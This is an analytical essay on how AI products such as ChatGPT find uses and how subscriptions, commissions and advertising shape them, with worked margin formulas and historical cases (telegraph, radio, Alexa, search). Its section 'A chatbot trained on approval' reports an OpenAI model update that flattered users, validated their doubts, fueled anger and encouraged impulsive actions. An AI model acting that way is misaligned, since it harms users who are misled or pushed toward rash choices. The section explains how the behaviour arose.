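### The search for uses of language models

OpenAI left much of the early search for uses to other people. It released the language model GPT-3 through an API in June 2020, and developers used it to build text adventure games and tools for writing advertising copy. In 2021 GitHub released Copilot, which ran on a related model and suggested code as a programmer typed.

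OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". The Atlantic later reported that some employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. The employees knew the capability well, since OpenAI had finished training the underlying model months earlier and was already selling access to similar ones, but they underestimated how many people would use it once anyone could talk to it.

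A chat box makes it very easy to look for a use. Testing an idea with the API meant writing a program, whereas a ChatGPT user only had to type a sentence. Suppose each idea has a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented number) of becoming a lasting use, independently of the others. A hundred attempts would then have only about a 10% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095), while ten thousand would find about ten on average.

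Programmers soon got into the routine of pasting code into the chatbot, copying the answer back, running it and returning with the error message. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI released coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, that could do the whole loop by editing files and running the tests themselves. The suppliers turned something their users were already doing into a product, as the telephone companies had eventually done with gossip.

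### What people use ChatGPT for

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used records that outside researchers lack, since most of them worked at OpenAI. They sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. A language model sorted the messages by topic, by whether they were for work, and by whether the user was asking for information, getting something done or expressing a feeling. No person read the messages. The sample covered adults on consumer plans and left out business accounts, deleted conversations and users who had opted out of training.

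In June 2024, 47% of messages were for work. A year later 27% were, although work messages had more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day. Other messages had grown eightfold, from 238 million to 1.9 billion a day. The share changed mainly because existing users' habits shifted, and much less because new users had different interests. We would expect this if people were still finding uses for the product.

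People used ChatGPT for practical guidance, information or writing in nearly 80% of conversations. Writing was the most common use at work, making up 40% of work messages in June 2025. But in about two thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they had supplied. About 10% of all messages were requests for tutoring or teaching.

Two of the findings conflict with other research. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 4.2% of messages were about programming, while an earlier study of Anthropic's Claude put the figure at 33% of work-related conversations. They attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to the Claude study's narrower focus on work. They also found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% were games and role-play. A survey of online posts, by contrast, ranked therapy and companionship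 as the most common use of generative AI. People who post about their chatbots are probably not typical, so the message data are better evidence of how common these uses are. Still, 1.9% of the June 2025 volume would be about 50 million messages a day.

The newest figures come from OpenAI Signals, a dataset OpenAI updated in October 2026 with a million consumer messages for each month since July 2024. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) covers all of the dataset's files and reports large changes.

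| Share of consumer messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, math and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

OpenAI revised the figures for earlier months for this release. Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that the new series therefore does not line up with the 2025 paper. The drop in non-work messages from 73% in June 2025, by the old count, to 67.8% in September 2026, by the new one, doesn't show that people have gone back to using ChatGPT for work. The users have also changed. People aged 65 and over tripled their share of messages, to 2.7%, and users with typically feminine first names went from 42.2% to 51.8%. Some of the shift in topics since 2024 may come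 from these newer users.

The fall in programming probably reflects many users' move from the chatbot to a coding agent, though it could be misread as a loss of interest in using AI to write code. The dataset leaves out Codex and business accounts, where we would expect to find many professional programmers. The rise in images shows that improving a product can increase its use. 凤凰网's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese report on an OpenAI study from August, links the rise to the release of a new image generator in April.

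OpenAI's researchers have described the overall trend in use differently at different times. In 2025 Chatterji and colleagues found that asking was growing faster than doing. The August 2026 study described a move from answering questions to carrying out tasks. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) announced data on 165 work activities. According to Rijo, the most common one in the United States was making decisions, which made up about a fifth of work requests. The chat box has become the standard product for consumers, but no single task dominates what they do with it. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use it for a broader range of tasks over time, so they still seem to be finding new uses.

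### When the search ends early

A rule can settle how a technology is used before people have finished looking for uses. The historian Menahem Blondheim, quoted by Broadband Breakfast, describes a 15-minute limit on the use of telegraph lines in New York. A legal exception let news organizations keep a line for hours. News was already the telegraph's most profitable business, and Blondheim argues that the exception locked in one-way transmission on a network that began as a way for two people to exchange messages.

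A large customer can have the same effect. In the 1950s the US Air Force wanted aircraft contractors to depend less on skilled machinists, who might go on strike. It paid for numerical control, in which a programmer's instructions guide the machine tool. Toolmakers thought the machines too expensive and complicated, so the Air Force bought a hundred for its contractors and made some contracts conditional on their use. The historian David Noble, whose account the Boston Fed summarizes, believes this shut out simpler and cheaper systems that relied more on the machinist.

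Suppliers can also block a use through their terms of sale. In September 2021 OpenAI cut off API access for Project December, a service that let people create chatbots with any personality they liked, after its developer, Jason Rohrer, refused to add the restrictions and monitoring the company wanted. Fifteen months later OpenAI released its own general chatbot. OpenAI had reasons to be careful, since it could not control what the bots told vulnerable users, but its terms limited how far developers who depended on its API could explore open-ended conversation.

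Rosenberg recommended that governments support many lines of research and commit to large projects in stages, because nobody can tell early on which use will matter. An early decision by a regulator or a dominant firm makes the next few years easier to predict, since forecasters need to know only what that organization wants, but it is a less reliable guide to the long run. AT&T's managers resisted sociable calls for about 30 years before the company began to sell them. Numerical control did not spread widely until the mid-1970s, when Japanese firms replaced its fixed circuits with a small computer that users could reprogram.

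## How the need for revenue selects the product

Even when people have found a use for a technology, a supplier may not support that use, because doing so costs money and may not bring any in. With older software, the extra cost was close to zero. For example, once a company had written a word processor, it paid nothing for another hour of typing. A supplier of language models has to run expensive computers for every reply, so it can lose more money the more people use the product.

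### The margin on each user

When users pay directly, this formula gives a rough estimate of what the supplier gains or loses on an average user in a month:

margin per user = (share who pay × price) − (uses × cost per use)

Suppose that 5% of users pay $20 a month and the rest pay nothing (all the numbers here are invented). The supplier takes in 0.05 × $20 = $1 per user each month. If the average user asks for 200 text replies a month at $0.002 each, the cost is $0.40 and the supplier keeps $0.60. If the average user instead spends ten hours a month talking to the same model by real-time video, at $0.50 an hour, the cost is $5 and the supplier loses $4. With 100 million users, the supplier would gain $60 million a month if they used the model through text, or lose $400 million a month if they used it through video.

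The video product would break even if 25% of users paid, if the cost fell to $0.10 an hour, or if the supplier limited everyone to two hours a month. The easiest solution is probably to offer video only to subscribers. The average cost per user would then be 5% of $5, or $0.25, leaving a margin of $0.75, which is higher than for text. But a subscriber who used video for more than 40 hours a month would cost more than the $20 fee, and the people keenest to subscribe would probably be the heaviest users. We might therefore expect text to be free for everyone and video to be an extra for subscribers, with a time limit. So the formula can help predict who gets access to a product and on what terms, as well as whether it exists.

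A company with a positive margin can still be unprofitable, because the formula leaves out staff and model training costs. When a supplier is deciding whether to add a feature to an existing product, the formula should count only the extra revenue from that feature, not payments from subscribers who would have paid anyway.

Other kinds of payment change the first half of the formula. If the supplier charges a fee for each use, it benefits from heavy use, but each use has to be worth the fee to the customer. If it sells hardware, the buyer pays once, but the supplier has running costs for as long as the device lasts. If it relies on commissions, it earns only from uses that end in a purchase.

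### The assistant that plays video games

In August 2021 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a year-by-year scenario up to 2026 in which AI assistants could play video games with their users. The assistants came roughly on time, but playing games with users did not become a standard feature. Kokotajlo had expected it because AI could already play video games, so developers would only have to add games to the training data.

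Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he "should have done more napkin math about the business side" of his prediction. Most video games are visual and many run in real time, so a model playing them has to process a constant stream of images. It processes them as *tokens*, the small units into which a model divides whatever it reads or sees, and each token costs money. Kokotajlo called this "super expensive" and doubted that OpenAI would earn much more by announcing that ChatGPT could play Minecraft.

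For a rough estimate using the invented prices above, suppose one user in ten plays for ten hours a month at $0.50 an hour. This adds $0.50 per user to the supplier's monthly costs. If the feature persuades another 0.5% of all users to subscribe at $20, revenue rises by only $0.10 per user. To break even, the supplier would need to raise the share of users who pay from 5% to 7.5%, which is a large increase for one feature to produce.

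Forecasters in 2021 didn't know what a visual token would cost in 2026, but they could have worked out that an hour of video contains far more data than an hour of typed conversation, and asked who would pay to process the extra data. Kokotajlo's explanation is plausible, though he gave it after the fact and cost may not have been the only obstacle. Models may have been worse at unfamiliar games than he assumed, and many game companies ban automated players.

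### Voice assistants

Most uses of Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, were cheap to support but brought in almost no money.

In 2014 Amazon launched the Echo, a speaker with Alexa built in, and generally sold it at or below what it cost to make. *Alexa Is in Millions of Households—and Amazon Is Losing Billions*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Kanebridge News, compares this to Gillette's practice of selling razors cheaply to make money on the blades. Amazon hoped that owners would order goods by talking to the speaker. Dave Limp, who ran the devices business, said in 2019 that "we make money when people actually use the device".

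Outside forecasters also expected people to shop by voice. In 2018, OC&C Strategy Consultants estimated that Americans had spent $1.8 billion on voice shopping in 2017 and predicted $40 billion by 2022, according to *Voice Shopping to Reach $40 Billion in U.S* (2018). The firm also expected the share of homes with a smart speaker to rise from 13% to 55%. Fox Business' *Voice shopping sales to reach $40B by 2022* reports that the findings came from a survey of 1,500 speaker owners.

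The forecast looks much bolder once we see that it relied more on new shopping habits than on new speakers. If the average home with a speaker had kept spending the same amount, the rise from 13% to 55% of homes would have brought sales to about $7.6 billion (1.8 × 55/13). To reach $40 billion, average spending per home with a speaker also had to grow more than fivefold. OC&C found that 36% of owners shopped by voice. Even if every owner had shopped by voice and spent as much as the existing voice shoppers, the total would have been only about $21 billion.

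By 2024 there were more than 500 million devices with Alexa worldwide, but people used the Echo mostly for free functions such as setting alarms and checking the weather. One former senior employee worried that Amazon had hired 10,000 people and built "a smart timer". Amazon told the Journal that more than half of Echo owners had used it to shop, but would not say how often or how much they bought. Former members of the Alexa shopping team said the revenue was not meaningful. Both statements can be true, because Amazon's figure includes owners who bought something only once.

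Amazon's devices business lost more than $25 billion between 2017 and 2021. Not all of the loss came from Alexa, because the figure also covers other products, including a home robot that cost more than $1 billion to develop. The Kindle e-reader and the Ring doorbell were profitable. A Kindle is not much use without books, so its owners buy them, and more than half of the people who buy a Ring camera doorbell also pay for a security subscription. An Echo owner, by contrast, can set an alarm on the Alexa speaker without buying anything more.

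Amazon was slow to act on this partly because an internal measure, "downstream impact", credited each device with some of what its owners later spent at Amazon. If a customer bought an Echo and a Fire TV stick and then joined Prime, Amazon's membership program, both teams could claim part of the same subscription. Andy Jassy, who became chief executive in 2021, often asked teams to show how they would make a profit without this measure. Fortune (2022) reported that the devices division would be hit hardest by about 10,000 layoffs. In 2025 Amazon announced Alexa+, which uses language models, at $19.99 a month or free with Prime. Amazon had switched from seeking commissions on shopping to selling subscriptions, though the revenue from Prime members is still indirect.

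### How AI companies earned money in 2026

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said businesses and consumers each accounted for about half. *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that business revenue doubled in three months, while consumer revenue grew by 20%.

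Most of the consumer half comes from subscriptions. According to figures relayed in *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), nearly 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay, or a little over 8%. Dividing $5 billion by three months and 1.2 billion users gives about $1.40 per user per month, close to the $1 in the invented example. Advertising, which was bringing in $1 billion a year by the end of August, probably made up about a twentieth of that.

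A supplier that charges a flat monthly price benefits most from uses that cost it little and give people a reason to keep paying, such as editing a letter or explaining homework. Kokotajlo told Collier that someone at OpenAI believed the product teams were in effect training ChatGPT to retain users and persuade them to upgrade. This is one person's opinion, reported secondhand, but a company that depends on subscriptions would have good reason to train its product this way.

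Businesses will pay for much more expensive uses if these save their employees' time. Suppose a coding agent uses $10 of computing on a task that would take a programmer an hour, and that hour costs the employer $80. The supplier can charge $20, and both sides benefit. If a consumer on a $20 monthly subscription used $10 of computing for an evening's entertainment, half of the month's fee would be gone. This largely explains why agents that work for a long time on one task became a business in programming before they did in the home. OpenAI charges API customers by use, so it does not lose money when a customer's program runs all night, as long as the fee covers the cost.

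OpenAI seems to have chosen its products this way. 孙 relays The Information's report that it put more resources into Codex, its coding agent, and gave up some other projects, including a video app. We do not know what the app cost per user, but by the formula, we would expect a company to drop a product that is expensive to run and brings in little revenue. Friar credited the growth in business revenue to products for coding and cybersecurity, which were also bringing OpenAI's "dots" agents into companies.

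Anthropic depends more heavily on businesses and programmers than OpenAI does. 孙 puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, compared with about $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Its revenue lead over OpenAI is partly due to accounting. 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts the sales that cloud companies make on its behalf as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

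A large net loss also doesn't always mean that a company's business customers pay too little. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing showed a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the loss to notes that the company had to revalue as its stock rose, and reports a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026.

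### Shopping inside ChatGPT

Commissions seemed a promising way to earn money from ChatGPT's free users. In September 2025, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products without leaving the chat. Merchants would pay a "small fee" on each sale (Value Added Resource, *OpenAI Hits Pause on “Buy in ChatGPT”*). Fortune (2025) wrote that Instant Checkout might take a significant share of the market from Google's search advertising.

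A small fee brings in much revenue only if users buy a lot. If the fee were 2% (an invented figure), a $50 purchase would bring in $1. To match the $1 per user in the subscription example, OpenAI would need every user to make a purchase of that size every month. If one user in fifty did, it would earn two cents per user.

OpenAI dropped this version of Instant Checkout after about six months. People used ChatGPT to research products but seldom to buy them, according to Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT's Instant Checkout* (2026). Etsy, one of the first sellers to join, did not see a large volume of sales. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that Walmart had offered about 200,000 products from November 2025 and found that shoppers were about a third as likely to buy in the chat as when they clicked through to its website. Some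 of that gap may have arisen because the products differed or because people who click through are already keener to buy. But a retailer that believed the figure would expect to lose about two-thirds of its sales by selling in the chat, and to pay a fee on the rest.

Daniel Danker of Walmart said that customers did not want to pay for items one at a time, because they feared getting five boxes instead of one. Retailers also disliked the arrangement because they wanted to show shoppers other products, apply coupons and run their loyalty programs, none of which they could do well if the sale took place in someone else's app. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) conceded that the first version had not been flexible enough and said that merchants could use their own checkouts while OpenAI concentrated on helping people find products.

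As with the Echo, buying through ChatGPT worked technically and people were happy to ask questions, but they preferred to buy elsewhere. The difference is that research in ChatGPT sends shoppers to retailers, who value the traffic. Etsy was pleased with the visitors it got, and an AI supplier can charge for sending them, which is a form of advertising.

OpenAI tried again on November 13, 2026, when it launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay on websites with a temporary substitute for the user's card number. The user has to approve each purchase, for example with a fingerprint. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that OpenAI is not taking a cut for now and that the wallet is available only to American subscribers on the Pro plan, so shopping by agent is currently a benefit of a paid subscription.

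With the wallet, retailers keep control of prices, delivery and returns, which deals with some of their objections. But Amazon does not let agents buy on its site, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. It is also unclear how much effort an agent saves if its user has to check and approve every order. OpenAI expects people eventually to let agents buy things on their own within set limits, which would be a better test of whether people want agents to shop for them.

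### When products survive without paying their way

A product can lose money for years if someone is willing to cover the losses. Amazon supported the Echo with profits from its other businesses. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third. The company was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). During such a period, investors' expectations matter more than present margins, so a forecaster should ask how long the money will last and which products the company would cut first.

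Costs can also fall quickly enough to change whether a product is viable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 4, 2026, and the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol on September 30. By OpenAI's figures, Sol matched Astra on a test of complex software tasks at about a fifth of the cost per task. If the cost of real-time video fell by the same factor, from $0.50 an hour to $0.10, the hypothetical video product would break even with only 5% of users paying. Kokotajlo's prediction of a game-playing assistant may therefore still come true, but later than predicted. Lower costs would help a product like the Echo much less, because its main uses bring in no revenue.

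People can also pursue a use that no supplier would offer with an *open-weight model*, a trained model that its developer publishes for others to download and run. Someone who runs one at home pays for the computer and electricity, and can build a game-playing companion for fun even if no company could sell one at a profit. Hobbyists and researchers may therefore keep a use going until it is cheap enough to sell. Training the model still costs money, though, and a developer that gives its models away has to find that money elsewhere or stop publishing them.

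## How advertising and competition for attention change the product

A supplier can also give its product away and charge advertisers to reach its users. Advertisers pay because attention is scarce. In a 1971 essay quoted by Conversable Economist (2015), the economist Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it.

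Simon added that recipients bear most of the cost of information. He suggested that his friends work out what the New York Times cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel their subscriptions. He concluded that a new computer system saves an organization attention only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks".

In an *attention market*, suppliers compete for people's time and sell access to it, mostly to advertisers. A supplier's monthly revenue from an average user is:

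revenue per user = hours × ads per hour × price per ad

Suppose the user spends 20 hours a month on the product and sees 10 ads an hour, and advertisers pay $10 per thousand ads, or one cent each. The supplier earns 20 × 10 × $0.01 = $2 a month. If the user stays for 22 hours, the supplier earns $2.20, even if the product is no more useful. A version that did the same job in half the time would halve the revenue, unless people used the time they saved to do more with it.

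The supplier can also show more ads. Going from 10 an hour to 12 raises revenue by 20% if users spend the same number of hours on the product, and revenue still rises as long as they cut their hours by less than a sixth. Or the supplier can learn more about its users, so that advertisers pay more for each ad.

A supplier has a reason to prolong use only when an hour costs less to provide than advertisers will pay for it. In the example, an hour of use brings in ten cents. A radio station gains from every extra hour because an additional listener costs it nothing. A chatbot that talked by real-time video, at an invented cost of $0.50 an hour, would lose 40 cents on each hour.

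### Radio

Guglielmo Marconi expected people to use radio for private messages between two points that no wire could connect, such as two ships. According to Rosenberg, the customers Marconi had in mind were steamship companies, newspapers and navies. In 1915, J. J. Carty, chief engineer of the New York Telephone Company, similarly described the wireless telephone as an extension of the wire network into inaccessible places. One man who later became a leader of the broadcasting industry could think of only one regular use for it, the Sunday sermon, because that was the only occasion on which one person regularly addressed a mass public.

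Anyone with a receiver could listen to a radio transmission, which was a defect in a private message service. Broadcasters made this the main attraction, but they had no way to bill their listeners. At first, American companies hoped to make money by selling equipment. Westinghouse opened a station in Pittsburgh in 1920 to help sell its radio sets, and David Sarnoff, who later ran the Radio Corporation of America, expected to profit from selling a "radio music box" for the home. But stations had to keep paying for programs every day, even after a household had bought its set.

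In 1922 AT&T's New York station, WEAF, began selling airtime, much as the company sold telephone calls. A real estate firm bought ten minutes to promote apartments in Queens. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, objected that year to letting radio drown in "advertising chatter". By the 1930s soap manufacturers were paying for daytime serials whose stories continued from day to day, giving the audience a reason to come back.

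Britain had the same technology but funded programs through a license that households with a radio had to buy, and the BBC carried no advertising. The physics of radio made it hard to charge for each program, but it did not determine who would pay instead. A forecaster in 1920 could have narrowed the possible payers to set makers, advertisers and the public (through a compulsory fee), and then asked what kind of program each would want.

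### Software agents and recommender systems

In the 1990s some computer scientists hoped that software would protect people's attention, as Simon had recommended. The Elon/Pew Predictions Database records two forecasts from 1995 that put the user in control. Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab told Wired that agents would be "always looking to help the user", and she expected her mail-sorting agent to become a product within about two years. Nicholas Negroponte, who founded the lab, wrote that people would tell an agent what they wanted. The agent would screen information for them and let sellers know, anonymously, that someone was looking for a certain product.

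In late 1994, Maes's group released HOMR, a music recommendation website that Johnson describes in *Intelligent Agent*. Users rated artists from 1 to 7, and the software recommended the favorites of people who had rated the same artists similarly. Maes called this *collaborative filtering*. In 1995 she and her students started a company, Firefly, which added profile pages, messages and groups. Microsoft bought it in 1998, mainly for its user identity software, and the site closed the next year.

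The technique survived in *recommender systems*, which choose the items to show each user, usually by predicting what that user will click on or watch. Amazon used it to suggest books, Netflix to suggest films and Spotify to make playlists.

A recommender can serve different goals with the same data. Suppose it predicts that a user would rate one video 7 and watch it for ten minutes, but would rate another 4 and watch it for an hour. An agent working for the user would show the first. A platform that earns ten cents from advertisers for each hour watched would make less than two cents from the first and ten cents from the second.

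Advertising is only part of the reason control passed from users to platforms. Netflix and Spotify get most of their revenue from subscriptions, and Amazon began by selling goods. Collaborative filtering also requires someone to collect many people's choices in one place. Maes told Edge that her agents did not need to be smart, because they gathered what other people had learned and passed it on. The company that runs the central database can decide what to use it for. Marketers saw its potential early. Johnson quotes a BusinessWeek report that Firefly's agents might let them send each customer a personalized pitch for a tenth of the cost of older direct marketing. Maes later said she and her colleagues had been "a little bit naive" about how people would use the technology in the long run.

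Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, had warned of something close to this in the mid-1990s. If people see the world through agents, he wrote in *Agents of Alienation*, "advertising will transform into the art of controlling agents", by bribing or hacking them. He expected agents to become a bottleneck for information and to work from a crude, self-reinforcing picture of each user. Someone interested in Balinese ritual would be classed as interested in travel and shown a travel game show. In *My Problem with Agents*, a shorter piece for Wired, he predicted that advertising agencies would become "counter-agent agencies". They would learn how agents worked and attract them as flowers attract bees, while people without that knowledge would become invisible.

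Lanier was right that advertisers would pay to influence what the software showed people. Search engine optimization, in which website owners design pages to rank highly, closely resembles his counter-agents. He was less accurate about who would be in control, because he imagined advertisers corrupting agents from outside, whereas the platforms that ran the recommenders openly sold advertisers access. His main objection, though, was that people would simplify themselves to make agents look clever, which is much harder to check. Still, by asking who would want to influence an agent and how they would try, he learned more about its eventual form than Maes and Negroponte did by asking how it could help its user.

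### Search engines

Sergey Brin and Larry Page published a paper about their prototype of Google in 1998, while they were at Stanford. As Ara (2025) recounts, they argued that advertising often made search engines less useful, because companies that relied on it would tend to favor the advertisers. For example, their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of the dangers of phoning while driving. They thought a search engine paid to show phone advertisements would have trouble justifying that result to its advertisers.

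Google began selling advertisements in 2000. Brin and Page had accurately described the incentive that advertising creates, but they still built the company on it, probably because their free service was costly to run and they had no better way to pay for it. Forecasters should therefore be careful about treating a founder's dislike of a business model as evidence that the company will avoid it.

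The incentive was a little different from radio's. Google labeled its advertisements, kept them separate from the unpaid results and came to charge mainly for clicks:

revenue per user = searches × ads per search × chance of a click × price per click

This formula doesn't include the time people spend on the site. A search engine can earn a lot from someone who clicks on an advertisement and leaves within ten seconds. It gains little by keeping people on the page, but a good deal by giving advertisements more space and making them look more like ordinary results. Brin and Page were therefore right to worry about bias, but their argument does not imply that search engines will be designed to be addictive.

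### Advertising in ChatGPT

Speaking at Harvard's Memorial Church on May 1, 2024 (Harvard Magazine, 2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made much the same argument as Brin and Page. He said he hated ads and that they "fundamentally misalign a user's incentives with the company providing the service", according to DT Next's *For whose sake*. He called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling".

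Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot* traces how Altman's position on advertising changed. At Harvard he called it a last resort. In March 2025 he preferred the idea of charging about 2% on purchases that began with ChatGPT's research, which resembles the checkout plan OpenAI later tried and dropped. By mid-2025 he was "not totally against" advertising, and later that year he said he loved the ads on Instagram. By then OpenAI had forecast, in an internal document, $1 billion in revenue from free users in 2026.

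In January 2026, OpenAI said in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements would not affect answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that it would not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". It began testing advertisements in the United States on February 9. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid plan see labeled advertisements below answers. OpenAI chooses these by the topic of the conversation, past chats and how the user responded to earlier advertisements, and keeps them away from subjects such as health and politics. Free users can turn advertisements off if they accept fewer messages a day.

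In March OpenAI reported that its advertising test had shown no effect on its measures of consumer trust. The test had run for less than seven weeks, and PPC Land reported that about 85% of users were eligible to see advertisements but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day. We can therefore infer little from this result about how people would react to many more advertisements.

OpenAI first charged advertisers $60 per thousand views, but the price had fallen to $25 by the time PPC Land compared it with the wider market. In April OpenAI began to let advertisers pay by the click, with bids of $3 to $5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. Charging by the click moved OpenAI's incentives closer to Google's. At $3 a click, 2% of views must lead to a click for OpenAI to earn what it did at $60 per thousand.

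By August, advertising revenue had reached a rate of $1 billion a year in less than 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Sarah Friar said in early December that the rate had reached $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a day of heavy online shopping. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) cautions that the last figure may reflect a seasonal peak.

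The Next Web reports that OpenAI had projected $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for 2026. Even on the generous assumption that revenue ran at an annual rate of $1 billion from the launch through August, $2 billion from September through November and $3 billion throughout December, the total would be about $1.3 billion. OpenAI seems to have been right about who would pay but too optimistic about how quickly revenue would grow.

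OpenAI's advertising brings in $2 billion a year. With 1.2 billion weekly users, that is about 14 cents per user per month, the price of five or six advertisements at $25 per thousand views. OpenAI could therefore increase revenue far more by showing advertisements to more of its users than by getting everyone to stay 10% longer. It will have more reason to prolong conversations if it reaches the point where users won't tolerate more advertisements per hour.

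### How well the advertisements work

If advertisements don't sell anything, advertisers will eventually pay less, and each hour of attention will be worth less to the supplier. The early results for ChatGPT are poor. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculates that a click would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the return they get from Google. One known account paid $1.72 per click, which would bring in $0.89 of sales at the average result. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S*, reports that most advertisers in the data got no sales from these visits.

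The comparison may make Google's advertisements look more effective than they are, because some people who click on a search advertisement would have bought the product anyway. The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis tested this at eBay in 2012. When the company stopped advertising on searches for its own name, almost all the visitors it would have paid for arrived through the unpaid results. A count of sales per visit can also miss purchases by ChatGPT users who are still comparing products and buy days later on another device. Osmundson (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Are Growing Fast*, warns advertisers that cheap clicks and comparisons with Google can both mislead, and recommends judging the advertisements by qualified leads and sales.

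Advertisers may be paying partly to experiment, as they did with earlier media. The incentive exists as long as they pay, whether or not the advertisements work. But OpenAI would need much better results than these to approach the $100 billion it projected for 2030.

### A chatbot trained on approval

A supplier can make a product too eager to please even if it sells no advertisements. OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24, 2025, more than nine months before the chatbot carried its first advertisement. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days later.

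OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail what went wrong. After a model has learned to predict text, OpenAI trains it further by *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

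A small change in how much each training signal counts can change which reply training favors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives a candid reply 0.9 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.9. If the two signals count equally, the candid reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70. If users' ratings count for 60% of the total, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.72, and training will push the model toward flattery.

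Before the release, OpenAI ran *A/B tests*, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's account of the episode supports the conclusion that the company trained the model partly on users' immediate approval, which can differ from what is good for them. It does not show that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to be addictive, though people often cite the episode as proof of this. Approval and time spent are different measures, but people probably return more often to a chatbot that agrees with them.

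### Feeds of generated video

OpenAI moved closest to the business of television and social media with Sora, an app with a feed of short AI-generated videos. It launched the app with a new video model on September 30, 2025 (OpenAI, *Sora 2 is here*, 2025). Altman had studied TikTok to prepare for it. He later said he had made himself "get addicted" and deleted TikTok after scrolling for three hours one Saturday (Constantin, *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, 2026).

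In March 2026, OpenAI decided to drop Sora, its video app, as it put more resources into Codex. Sora has been unavailable since April 26. Constantin's article says OpenAI dropped the app because it used too much computing power, although the headline suggests it was because the app was addictive.

The attention formula helps explain the problem. Suppose a ten-second clip costs $0.50 to generate (an invented figure) and an hour of viewing brings in ten cents, as before. The clip needs five hours of viewing, or 1,800 views, to cover its cost. A few popular clips would easily reach that, but most clips on any video platform get far fewer views. TikTok's unpopular clips also bring in little, but its users bear the cost of filming them.

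Cost seems to have stopped Sora's feed of generated video, at least for now, though a forecaster who considered only how long people would watch might have expected such feeds to take over. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reports that OpenAI plans to revive Sora and that xAI and Google continued to work on video. People can also post generated clips on existing platforms, which sell advertisements beside the clips without paying to generate them, and this form may be more durable than a dedicated feed.

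### Companion chatbots

A *companion chatbot* is a chatbot that people use mainly for company, emotional support or role-play. Suppliers need users to keep coming back, and several have borrowed methods from games. Replika rewards regular visits with virtual currency that users can spend on their companion's appearance. Ani, a character that xAI added to its Grok chatbot in July 2025, had an affection score that rose or fell depending on what the user said, and higher scores unlocked new content.

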